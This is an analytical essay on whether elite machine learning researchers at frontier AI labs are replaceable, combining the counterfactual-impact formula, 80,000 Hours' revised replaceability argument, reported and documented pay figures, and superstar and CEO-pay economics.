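# How replaceable elite machine learning researchers are at frontier AI labs

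## What does it mean to say that a lab researcher is replaceable?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Training starts with pretraining, a long and expensive run in which a neural network learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. In post-training, staff then turn the result into a model that follows instructions, writes code or carries out tasks. Researchers at these companies design the networks, choose the data, run small experiments to find out which ideas will work at full scale, and work out why a large run has gone wrong.

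Much of this is capabilities work, which is meant to make models more powerful. Safety work aims to reduce the risk that AI models cause serious harm. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, lists several kinds of safety job in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). They include researching alignment (getting systems to do what people intend) and interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its output), designing company rules for releasing new systems, and protecting a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft. The two kinds of work overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is widely considered an alignment technique, but it arguably sped up the whole field.

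People who take capabilities jobs despite worrying about where AI is heading often argue that so many people apply to these companies that somebody else would do the work if they said no. Whether that is true matters to anyone who thinks powerful AI could end in catastrophe. 80,000 Hours believes that the overwhelming majority of roles at frontier labs speed up progress towards very powerful systems, whether through research, sales or fundraising, and that faster progress leaves everyone less time to make those systems safe. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no lab has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people, and that the leading labs spend most of their resources on making such AI function at all. It also argues that one extra researcher probably wouldn't improve the odds much from the inside. A reader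 who accepts that, but still thinks one extra capabilities researcher does real damage, needs to explain why an additional person matters in capabilities work but not in safety work.

The issue came up again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (The Next Web) reported that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that he said he was leaving the industry. Others had resigned with similar warnings, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Whatever its effect on public debate, Coxon's resignation did little to slow AI development if Anthropic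 could replace him within weeks with someone just as good, and slowed it somewhat if not.

### A formula for true impact

A person's replaceability in a job is the share of their contribution that the world would still get if they did not take the job. The 80,000 Hours article *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, by co-founder Benjamin Todd, gives the usual example of a surgeon, who in this case performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, who would have saved many of the same patients. Her true, or counterfactual, impact is the difference between what happens when she takes the job and what would have happened otherwise, which is probably less than the 100 lives a naive count would credit to her.

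As a formula:

True impact = C − N + E

Here C is what the person contributes in the job, and N is what the next-best candidate, whom the employer would have hired instead, would have contributed. E adjusts for what that candidate does elsewhere because they didn't get the job.

Todd gives only the figure of 100, so suppose that the next-best surgeon would have saved 90. If that surgeon is turned down and leaves medicine for work that saves nobody, the first surgeon's true impact is 100 − 90 = 10 lives, and she is 90% replaceable. Suppose instead that the rejected surgeon saves 60 people at a hospital that could find no one else. The first surgeon's true impact is then 100 − 90 + 60 = 70 lives, and she is only 30% replaceable, even though the gap in skill between the two surgeons is the same.

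The employer may also fail to find anyone. If p is the probability that it fills the post, the expected true impact is C − p × (N − E). If the post would certainly stay empty, p = 0 and the true impact is C.

Taking an average can easily overstate C. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* starts from an estimate that a British doctor saves about 70 lives over a career, which comes from dividing medicine's whole contribution to health by the number of doctors. It then warns that this figure is a poor guide to what one additional doctor would achieve. Most fields have diminishing returns, and in medicine the existing doctors already treat the most urgent cases.

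E is also awkward because the displaced candidate may care about different things. The forum post *replaceability with differing priorities* argues that someone who takes a job an equally good candidate would have filled may mostly be freeing that candidate to pursue their own priorities. In a lab, the runner-up for an alignment job might go and do capabilities work at a competitor. For a person worried about AI risk, E would then be negative.

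The formula also covers only one option. A person comparing two careers has to work out the same sum for both.

### The post, the lab and the field

"Someone else would do it" can mean that the lab would fill the post, that the lab would progress just as fast, or that AI as a whole would. People shift between these meanings, but a researcher may be replaceable in one sense and not in another.

The argument that someone else would fill the post assumes a fixed number of posts, and some employers do not work that way. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn describes the trading firm Jane Street as hiring every qualified person it can find, so someone who turns down such a firm leaves it one person smaller. For more conventional employers, Kuhn uses the textbook model of supply and demand. When one person withdraws, pay rises slightly and draws in a substitute part of the time, so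 total employment falls by e_d / (e_s + e_d) of a job, where e_d and e_s are the elasticities of demand for workers and supply of workers (how strongly each responds to pay). With equal elasticities, that is half a job. Todd, commenting under Kuhn's post, put the range at 0.2 to 0.8.

Jane Street's policy, taken literally, would make e_d infinite and the loss a full job. Another commenter doubted that any employer is that extreme, since firms tend to lower their hiring bar over time as people leave a sector. This is a good objection, and it implies that the loss is less than a full job, but it is no reason to think the loss is close to zero.

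A lab may move more slowly than before even after it fills the post. Whether it does depends on the difference between C and N, and on whether the lab is short of skilled people. A lab that has more good ideas than computers to test them on might leave a post empty without slowing down much.

The field is harder still, because the substitute has to come from somewhere. Suppose that a researcher who would add 10 units of progress at one lab declines and leaves AI, and that the lab hires a next-best candidate who adds 8. The lab is down 2 units. The loss to the field depends on where the candidate was before:

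| Where the next-best candidate comes from | Loss to the lab | Loss to the field |
|---|---|---|
| Outside frontier AI | 2 | 2 |
| A rival lab, where the candidate added 7 and a newcomer now adds 5 | 2 | 4 |
| A rival lab, where the candidate added 7 and nobody takes over | 2 | 9 |

The middle row is a short displacement chain, a series of job moves that one decision sets off. Real chains can be longer. Todd (2012) calls this complication the Iteration Effect in the thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*. Todd argues that comparing a worker only with their direct replacement gives the wrong answer, because every later step in the chain has consequences too.

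The table assumes that progress adds up across companies. This tends to overstate a researcher's contribution, because labs often pursue the same improvements. If a rival would have made the same discovery four months later, the field would lose only four months without the researcher. 80,000 Hours says that a faster lab may push others to race, or its insights may leak to them, but its gains can also come at their expense because labs compete for the same limited computing power, staff and investment.

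A recruiter has reason to care only about a researcher's effect on the lab, while a researcher worried about catastrophe from AI ultimately cares about their effect on the whole field. Evidence about what an employer would lose is therefore only part of what the worried researcher needs to know.

### How 80,000 Hours promoted the argument and then revised it

80,000 Hours did more than most to popularise this reasoning, mainly to support earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Its early post *The replaceability effect* used the example of investment banking and assumed for the sake of argument that banking does harm. Many people want the top jobs, so refusing one mostly changes who holds it. A banker who gives half of her income to the best charities would do far more good than whoever took her place, since the top fifth of spenders donated about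 0.4% of what they spent.

The post dealt only briefly with the most important terms in the formula. It said that selection at the top was probably close to random and that differences in ability were slight. It acknowledged the chain of displaced candidates but set it aside because the effects would be small in such a competitive industry. It claimed only that the harm was somewhat smaller than it first appeared.

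Readers took away a stronger claim, which Kuhn attacked, that an unethical industry does exactly the same damage whether or not a given person joins it. Todd replied in the comments that 80,000 Hours had never said so. But in a revised account in July 2015, he conceded that the organisation had on occasion suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used the idea as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. He apologised, chiefly because he feared that the argument had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations. *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of its errors, includes this "overly simple view of replaceability", which the organisation failed to correct vigorously once the misunderstanding had spread.

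Todd's reasons fit the formula closely. The employer might not be able to hire anyone else at the same salary, so p is below 1. The offer goes to the top candidate, and organisations often report that the next one is a much worse fit, so N may be well below C. The displaced candidate goes on to do something else, so E is rarely zero. In a very harmful job, even a worker who is 50% replaceable still does a great deal of harm, because half of the effect remains. Todd also raised moral objections that would apply even if the substitute were perfect.

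Todd withdrew only part of the argument. He still held that true impact is usually smaller than it looks and that donations are harder to replace than labour, but he no longer concluded that the impact is negligible. He offered no measurements to support this change, and he called the typical importance of replaceability highly uncertain. Much of the difference between the banking post and the revision depends on how much better the best candidate is than the next, a factual question on which neither piece had data.

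The later guide to frontier labs applies the revised view to AI. It argues that the replaceability defence is weak because a job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the runner-up, and because high salaries and rapid hiring suggest that labs are short of talent. Both points seem reasonable, but they concern lab staff in general and show at most that the company gets more work done. They do not establish the effect on the field.

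### Why elite researchers are a special case

Most people at a frontier lab, including many engineers, product managers and recruiters, have jobs for which the lab could find many qualified applicants. Elite researchers are the few people whom several labs try to hire by name. The Information's *What the Thinking Machines Shake-Up Reveals About the AI Talent Market*, about upheaval at the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, describes leading firms competing for a small pool of such people. Conclusions about ordinary staff do not apply to elite researchers, because almost every term in the formula is different for them.

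A lab may create a role for a particular person and drop it if that person declines. There is then no vacancy for someone else to fill, which makes p hard even to define. The lab can still spend the money and computing capacity it set aside for the role on something else.

The next-best candidate is also likely to work at a competitor already, so elite hires fall in the lower rows of the table more often than new graduates do. A substitute for a new graduate can come from outside the field, with little harm to anyone else's AI research.

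The effect of a refusal also depends on what the researcher does next. A sought-after researcher who rejects one lab's offer will often stay at another lab and do similar work, so the field may lose nothing even if the first lab ends up with far less than it hoped for. A refusal takes capabilities work out of the field only if the researcher leaves frontier AI, as Coxon said he would, or moves to safety work.

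Averages are also least useful for elite researchers. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds 1/6,000 to the effort. That is a defensible first guess for a typical newcomer, but it assumes that researchers contribute roughly equally. Labs that bid against each other for a few researchers are spending heavily on the assumption that they don't.

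## What have labs paid to hire and keep top researchers?

Frontier labs almost never disclose what they pay an individual researcher. Most of the famous figures come from journalists' unnamed sources, executives at rival companies or recruiters, and several have been denied. This section sorts pay figures into three grades. A documented figure comes from payroll records, company accounts or a securities filing. A reported figure comes from someone who claims to know the terms, and nobody involved has publicly contradicted it. A disputed figure is one that the company or the recruit has denied.

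Documented figures are much more reliable, but nearly all of them are averages across hundreds or thousands of people, so they can't confirm or rule out that Meta offered one man more than a billion dollars. They do show how far top pay had risen above ordinary pay before anyone reported such an offer.

### Payroll records for 42,000 AI researchers

The fullest payroll evidence comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses confidential US Census Bureau data to link the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to their jobs and earnings between 2001 and 2021.

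The publications came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of academic papers. The earnings came from reports that employers file for state unemployment insurance, which cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs in the United States. A name on a paper can fit many people, so the economists matched the two sources in three steps:

1. They searched for people with the author's name who lived within 50 miles of the institution printed on the paper.
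2. They found that institution in the Census Bureau's register of employers.
3. They kept a match only if payroll records placed the person at that employer within two years of the paper's publication.

This linked 63% of the paper-author pairs. Anyone who had published more in AI or a neighbouring field, such as computer vision, than in any other field counted as an AI researcher. "Industry" meant every employer outside higher education.

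In 2015 dollars, annual pay for industry researchers at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 (about $2.2 million in 2021 prices). Pay at the same percentile in universities rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap therefore grew by roughly 400%, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, while the equivalent gap for scientists in all fields grew by 75%.

Average pay in industry rose far less. Men doing AI research there averaged $120,000 a year in the first decade of the data and $158,000 in the second, while women's average rose from $88,000 to $113,000. At universities, AI researchers' average real pay fell by 22%, probably in part because the growing field brought in more doctoral students and temporary teachers. Pay rose steeply only for a small group at the top, starting in the early 2010s, about a decade before ChatGPT.

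The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who left universities for industry with others of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Including only people who changed jobs removes some of the difference between those who want to move and those who don't. Three years later, those who had gone to industry earned 63% more than those who had moved between universities. In science as a whole, the premium was 23%. Those who left for industry also published about 65% fewer papers and obtained 530% more patents. This makes elite researchers harder to study, because they publish less at about the time companies start paying heavily for them.

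The study is better evidence about the trend than about what the best-paid researchers earned. The $1.94 million is roughly the threshold for the top 1%, and people above it may have earned many times more. The data cover about 18,000 industry researchers from 2011 to 2021, so the top 1% would be about 180 people, at all kinds of employers from software companies to hospitals. The payroll records also leave out unexercised share options and capital gains, which probably matter most for the best paid, and they stop in 2021, before the bidding that produced the famous offers.

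### Paying for a company to get its staff

In 2024 the largest technology companies hired whole teams at once through acqui-hires, deals in which a company pays for a firm, or for a licence to its technology, mainly to obtain its staff. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the leaders of a well-known AI start-up and paid the start-up for a licence, leaving a smaller company that was still formally independent. In 2025 Google did the same with Windsurf, which made a coding tool, and Meta bought just under half of Scale AI, which supplies training data. The prices below are reported figures.

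| Deal | Price | What the buyer received besides staff | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection to Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | A licence to its models, and a waiver of legal claims over the hiring | Co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of about 70 staff |
| Adept to Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million | A licence to its technology | Chief executive David Luan, other co-founders and part of the team |
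| Character.AI to Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | A licence to its models | Co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, with about 30 of some 130 staff |
| Scale AI to Meta, June 2025 | About $14.3 billion | A 49% stake in the company | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and a few colleagues |
| Windsurf to Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | A licence to its technology | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and others, about 40 people in all |

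Licensing a company's technology and hiring its staff is quicker than buying the company and less likely to trigger a merger review, but regulators can still investigate. Britain's competition authority decided it could treat Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team as a merger, and then cleared it.

Dividing each deal's price by the number of people who moved gives about $90 million per person for Character.AI, $60 million for Windsurf and $9 million for Inflection. These figures are not estimates of anyone's pay, and are poor estimates of anyone's value.

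Much of the money in such deals goes to shareholders, including investors who never worked at the start-up and founders whose stakes reward them for having built it. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 宁 (2026) warns that ordinary staff left behind can find their options worthless. The buyer also gets more than people. Meta owns 49% of Scale, which has customers and revenue, and could sell that stake. Dividing $14.3 billion by the handful of people who left Scale with Wang would treat its data business as worthless.

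The division can also give too low a figure, because it leaves out the salaries and shares that the buyer separately promises to its new employees. It also averages over differences within the team. Shazeer co-wrote, with seven others, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If Google mainly wanted him, $90 million is far too low for Shazeer and far too high for most of the others. At best, the price of an acqui-hire shows what a buyer would pay for the team, technology and speed together.

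### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta's Scale deal was part of a larger recruitment drive. *Meta's $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company's Llama 4 model had met a lukewarm reception and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was personally recruiting for a new "superintelligence" team of about 50 people. Deedy Das, a venture capitalist, told Fortune he had heard from several people Zuckerberg tried to recruit that offers started at $2 million a year. His account is second-hand, but it is a more useful guide to the typical offer than the headline figures.

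The best-known figures come from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered many people on his team signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly pay above that.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, disputed this claim and told employees that Altman was being dishonest. He said that only a few people considered for senior posts had received offers on that scale, and that the money was a package of several elements, not a signing bonus. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, reportedly made a similar denial. After reports that Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai had each received $100 million for leaving OpenAI's Zurich office, Beyer called the story "fake news", according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg*.

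宁 writes that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta's offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value at stake. Mann was an executive at a competitor, though, not someone who had received an offer.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bosworth denied that the offers were widespread and that the money was a signing bonus, but he did not deny that a few packages were very large. Beyer denied a signing bonus, which leaves his total pay unknown. Both companies also had reasons to distort the facts. Altman could suggest that people who left OpenAI did so for money, while Meta wanted to keep future recruits from treating $100 million as a starting offer. Some packages probably reached nine figures over several years, but a $100 million payment just for joining remains unproven.

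Two individual packages are better documented. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme and worked at the Allen Institute for AI, agreed to $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first year. Ruoming Pang, who ran the team behind Apple's own AI models, reportedly received a package worth more than $200 million. Axios, citing Bloomberg, put his pay at "tens of millions of dollars per year", which is consistent with that total if the deal runs for several years. Both totals come from press reports, because neither man's contract is public.

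Packages like these consist largely of shares, so a headline total is an estimate of what a recruit will receive. Recruits normally get the shares in instalments and lose the remainder if they leave early, and the value of the shares they do get depends on Meta's share price.

### The $1.5 billion offer, and other refusals

Those conditions matter most in the case of Andrew Tulloch, who spent 11 years at Meta before leaving for OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founding Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta, after failing to buy the start-up, offered Tulloch a package that might be worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. That total assumed top bonuses and "extraordinary stock performance", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Taps Thinking Machines Co-Founder to Boost AI Expertise*. Stone called the description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous".

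Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later, in October 2025. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* reported that Thinking Machines confirmed his departure and attributed it to personal reasons. 杨 (2026) notes in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* that neither Meta nor Tulloch disclosed what he accepted. It is therefore wrong to say that Meta paid him $1.5 billion.

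Tulloch stayed at Meta for about 11 months. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he told colleagues in September 2026 that he was leaving, and that he had waited until the company launched its Muse models and assistant. He did not say where he was going, and Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company* (2026) could not establish why he left or what his next job would be. If his contract resembled the one reported in the news, he would have given up most of the money by leaving.

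Wired reported in July 2025 that Meta had also approached more than a dozen of Tulloch's colleagues at Thinking Machines, with some offers worth between $200 million and $500 million over four years, and that none had yet accepted. Meta disputed those details too, saying it had approached only a handful of people and that one offer was sizeable. Deitke reportedly rejected a first offer of about $125 million before Zuckerberg doubled it. According to Nolan, Meta also failed to recruit Noam Brown, a leading researcher at OpenAI, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who held a senior technical role at Google. No amounts have been made public for either man.

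Axios' list of Meta's recruits includes eight people from OpenAI. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT and GPT-4, became chief scientist of Meta's new team. Altman had said in June that none of his best people had accepted Meta's offers, but within about two months the departures made that hard to defend.

The refusals are evidence that even an enormous offer does not always secure a particular person. But the people who refused all stayed in AI, Brown and Kavukcuoglu at other frontier companies and Tulloch's colleagues at a start-up building AI tools.

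### What labs have paid to keep people

Rival offers also raise the pay of people who stay. Before Meta's campaign, OpenAI was already making counter-offers to keep researchers from leaving for Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Nolan, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million and share packages of more than $20 million. Top researchers at OpenAI reportedly earned over $10 million a year.

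These sums are at most a tenth of Meta's, but they may be closer to what a lab must pay to keep an elite researcher who is content to stay. A researcher who changes employers gives up unvested shares, familiar colleagues and ongoing projects, and the new employer has to compensate for all of that.

In August 2025, after losing staff to Meta, OpenAI reportedly promised special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. The bonuses ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million, payable over two years. Meta's offers to a few top researchers had thus helped raise pay for around a third of OpenAI's staff.

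Google reportedly used both money and contracts. Reuters wrote in May 2025 that Google DeepMind had offered some top researchers packages of $20 million a year, given AI researchers extra shares outside the normal annual round, and cut the wait for some shares from four years to three. Nolan adds that DeepMind held some staff in Britain to non-compete clauses that barred them from working for a competitor for six to 12 months. DeepMind paid their full salary during that time, even though they did no work for it.

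Competition for engineers has also pushed up pay in China. Recruiters told the Chinese outlet Tech Planet that in late 2025 a large technology company offered core engineers at leading model start-ups triple their pay, and the start-ups had to raise packages to about 10 million yuan to keep them. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports this account but does not name the company.

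### Pay in late 2026

Company filings now give a firmer picture of what frontier labs spend on staff as a whole. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before selling shares to the public. The company's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Pay in shares accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase, and cash pay for $510 million. Anthropic attributed the rise to growth in its workforce, from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026.

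Expenses of $3.152 billion over six months come to about $525 million a month, or $99,000 for each of 5,300 employees. But Anthropic was growing quickly, so it must have had fewer than 5,300 employees for most of that period, and the true average was higher. This fits the more than $100,000 per person per month that Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*.

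Each employee therefore costs Anthropic at least $1.2 million a year on average. The average includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers, and it measures the cost to the company, which may differ a good deal from what employees eventually get for their shares. Cash salaries are much lower. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was offering base salaries above $400,000.

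OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 employees in 2025, or about £2.3 million each, according to company accounts reported in Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). Shares made up £168 million of the total, and the average salary alone was roughly £794,000. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), citing the Guardian, puts the previous year's average at £1.1 million. It also reports that the London office employs people in sales, marketing and government affairs as well as researchers, and that researchers receive the largest packages.

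The $2 million minimum that Das described is well under twice the average yearly cost of an Anthropic employee, so it seems believable. Deitke's reported deal comes to about $62 million a year, roughly 50 times that average. Such a package would be exceptional even at a frontier lab, which is consistent with Bosworth's claim that only a few people received one.

In November 2026 the investor Jason Calacanis said on the podcast All-In that Anthropic had offered a new computer science graduate $40 million in shares over four years. 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) repeated the story in China. The offer would be worth about $10 million a year to someone with little or no record of work at a lab. The claim deserves caution because Calacanis was not a party to the offer and neither Anthropic nor the graduate has publicly confirmed it.

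Evidence on Chinese pay comes mostly from recruiters, who hear about many offers but also benefit when candidates expect higher pay. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, which draws on interviews with recruiters and company staff, describes pay that rises steeply toward a small group at the top. The dollar figures use a rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Group | Yearly package | How many people |
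|---|---|---|
| The very top | Over 100 million yuan ($15 million) | A few in each company's model team |
| Well-known specialists | Over 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) | About 10 to 20 at each large company |
| The most sought-after new graduates | 5 million yuan ($750,000) or more | Several dozen at each company |
| Ordinary AI researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan ($300,000 to $450,000) | The largest group |

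Pay has also risen for interns and ordinary researchers. Doctoral interns on core projects can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, up from an average of about 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier. An ordinary researcher who would have accepted a million yuan a year in 2025 now expects at least 2 million.

ChinaTechNews gives compatible figures for the second row. Specialists with three to five years' experience at DeepSeek, ByteDance's Seed team or Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, routinely command 10 million yuan or more in cash and shares. Recruiters say senior DeepSeek researchers are no longer interested in offers below 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. But the outlet also says elite packages have now reached 20 million yuan, a fifth of what 智能涌现 reports for the very top. The two outlets may be describing different people, since only a few researchers at each company reportedly earn 100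 million yuan, and a recruiter might never handle one of those deals. Until a Chinese company discloses a 100 million yuan contract, the 20 million figure is the better guide to what an elite researcher in China can expect.

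## What does very high pay show about how hard someone is to replace?

A $100 million pay package does not necessarily show that the person who receives it is irreplaceable, although it may seem that Meta would otherwise have hired someone who could do the same work for $2 million. The sum is very high even by the standards of American executives. Median pay for chief executives of S&P companies was $17.1 million in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

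A lab that offers a researcher $100 million probably believes that person is worth far more to it than a cheaper candidate. But a very small difference in ability can be worth $100 million to a company, and companies also pay for things other than ability.

Meta may also have failed to hire the people it most wanted. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes a message in which Sam Altman told OpenAI's researchers that Meta had failed to get its top choices and "had to go quite far down their list". Altman had reason to exaggerate, but if he was right, Meta offered very large sums to people it regarded as substitutes for its top choices.

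### The superstar effect

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in ability can lead to large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a large market and buyers cannot make up for lower quality by buying a larger quantity.

Anson Ho applies this theory to frontier labs in Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), starting with more familiar cases. Ho estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, while other very popular singers, such as Ed Sheeran and Lana Del Rey, earned roughly $5–25 million. Swift may be only slightly better than they are, if at all. But a recording can reach any number of listeners, and someone who prefers Swift gains little from hearing twice as much Sheeran. Plumbers can only fix one sink at a time, so a slightly better plumber can't take over the whole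 market. American labour statistics fit this pattern. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4.

The second condition matters because if two good researchers could always do the work of one brilliant researcher, no lab would pay the brilliant one more than the two good ones combined. More generally, wages need not be proportional to skill when employers must assign a single person to a job and can't combine many workers into one "super-worker" (Autor, 2026, *Superstars & Mediocrities*, MIT lecture slides).

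Ho argues that AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and a handful of models serve all of them, so one researcher's improvement can reach every user at once. Hiring more researchers doesn't easily make up for lower quality, because labs are short of computing power, which limits how many experiments they can run. Ho imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more of the very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all find the same two insights.

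The illustration shows why a lab might not be able to replace one person with several, but it is less helpful for judging the size of the gap. Three insights are 50% more than two, which is a big advantage by most standards, but Ho chose the numbers to explain the mechanism and did not measure anyone. The result also depends on the very good researchers all having the same blind spots. If a second one noticed a different insight, the pair would match the superstar. Ho accepts that researchers differ to some extent and can coordinate, and adds that one more superstar may be worth little to a lab that already has many.

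Under Rosen's theory, small gaps in ability can produce large gaps in pay, so very high pay doesn't show whether the ability gaps are small or large. Ho gives one reason they might be large. Research draws on several skills, such as inventing algorithms, writing reliable code and running many chips at once, and the effects of these skills may multiply. Someone who is 20% better than a colleague at each of five such skills would then be about 2.5 times as productive (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5).

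### How small can the gap be?

The best-known attempt to measure the talent behind very high pay concerns chief executives. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), built a model in which companies compete for executives and an executive's effect grows with the size of the company. In its simplest form:

Value added by the chief executive = C × S × T

Here S is the company's market value, T is the executive's talent and C measures how strongly talent affects value. (This C differs from the C for a person's contribution in the formula for true impact.) A given amount of talent adds ten times as much value at a company ten times as large, so the largest company can outbid everyone else for the best executive, the second largest gets the second best, and so on. At each step, the extra pay for a slightly better executive equals the extra value that executive adds to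 the hiring company.

This lets the economists work backwards from pay to talent. In 2004 the 250th-largest American company was worth about $25 billion, and its chief executive would have earned about $8.34 million. Gabaix and Landier ask how much the company's value would rise if it could have the best chief executive in the country for a year at no extra cost. With their estimates of how company sizes vary and how pay rises with size, the answer is:

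0.5 × (1 − 250^(−2/3)) × $8.34 million / $25 billion ≈ 0.016%

In the same model, the 250th company would gain about $4 million by hiring the best executive in place of its own. But the best executive earns 530% more than the 250th, or about $44 million a year more, so the 250th company has no reason to make the switch. The largest company does have a reason to pay the extra, because the same tiny advantage applies to a much larger business.

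The 0.016% figure depends on the model, but Gabaix and Landier also give a simpler argument that doesn't. If a $25 billion company chooses not to pay an extra $25 million for a better chief executive, it must think she would raise its value by less than 0.1%, since a larger gain would cover the cost.

Both arguments assume that companies judge talent sensibly. Gabaix and Landier measure talent as the market perceives it, from noisy evidence such as past results, and point out that true differences in ability are surely larger. Likewise, if AI labs can't tell which of two researchers is better, they will offer them similar pay even if one later turns out to be twice as productive.

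The evidence for the model is mixed. If pay depends on the size of the stakes, it should rise and fall with company value, even over periods too short for talent to change much. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that this happened during the financial crisis. From 2007 to 2009 the average value of large companies fell by 17% and chief executives' pay by 28%, and over the next two years value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. But the basic model doesn't explain why American executive pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, as the original 2008 paper acknowledges. *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?* used that paper's method and found no evidence that competition for talent explains the overall rise in pay. It did find that companies were more likely to reward executives for luck in industries where executives can easily change employers.

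These disputes are mainly about why executive pay rose, and a large organisation can still rationally pay a great deal for a small improvement.

### A $100 million edge at a frontier lab

Frontier labs spend enough for the same arithmetic to apply. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. That is more than the expense for the whole first half of the year, which *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports as $8.945 billion.

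Suppose that a lab spends $40 billion a year on compute, and that one candidate's decisions would let it get 0.25% more out of that compute than the next-best candidate's would. The edge might come from cancelling a few doomed experiments early or from finding a slightly more efficient way to train. Its value is:

0.25% × $40 billion = $100 million a year

The lab could therefore pay the better candidate up to $100 million a year more than the next-best one and still break even.

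This assumes that the candidate affects everything the lab does with its computers, which is generous. Much of a lab's compute serves customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for users, so research took about 60%. Most researchers also influence only a part of the research. The edge needed to justify an extra $100 million grows quickly as a person's reach shrinks:

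| What the researcher's decisions affect | Yearly compute | Edge worth $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| All of the lab's compute | $40 billion | 0.25% |
| All research compute, at 60% | $24 billion | 0.4% |
| A tenth of research compute | $2.4 billion | 4% |
| A hundredth of research compute | $240 million | 42% |

A chief scientist, or the inventor of a method that the whole lab adopts, might belong in the first two rows. A specialist whose work stays within one team belongs in the last, and would have to be much better than the alternative to be worth that much. The calculation values compute at cost, but a lab presumably expects to gain more from its compute than it spends, which would make the necessary edge smaller in every row.

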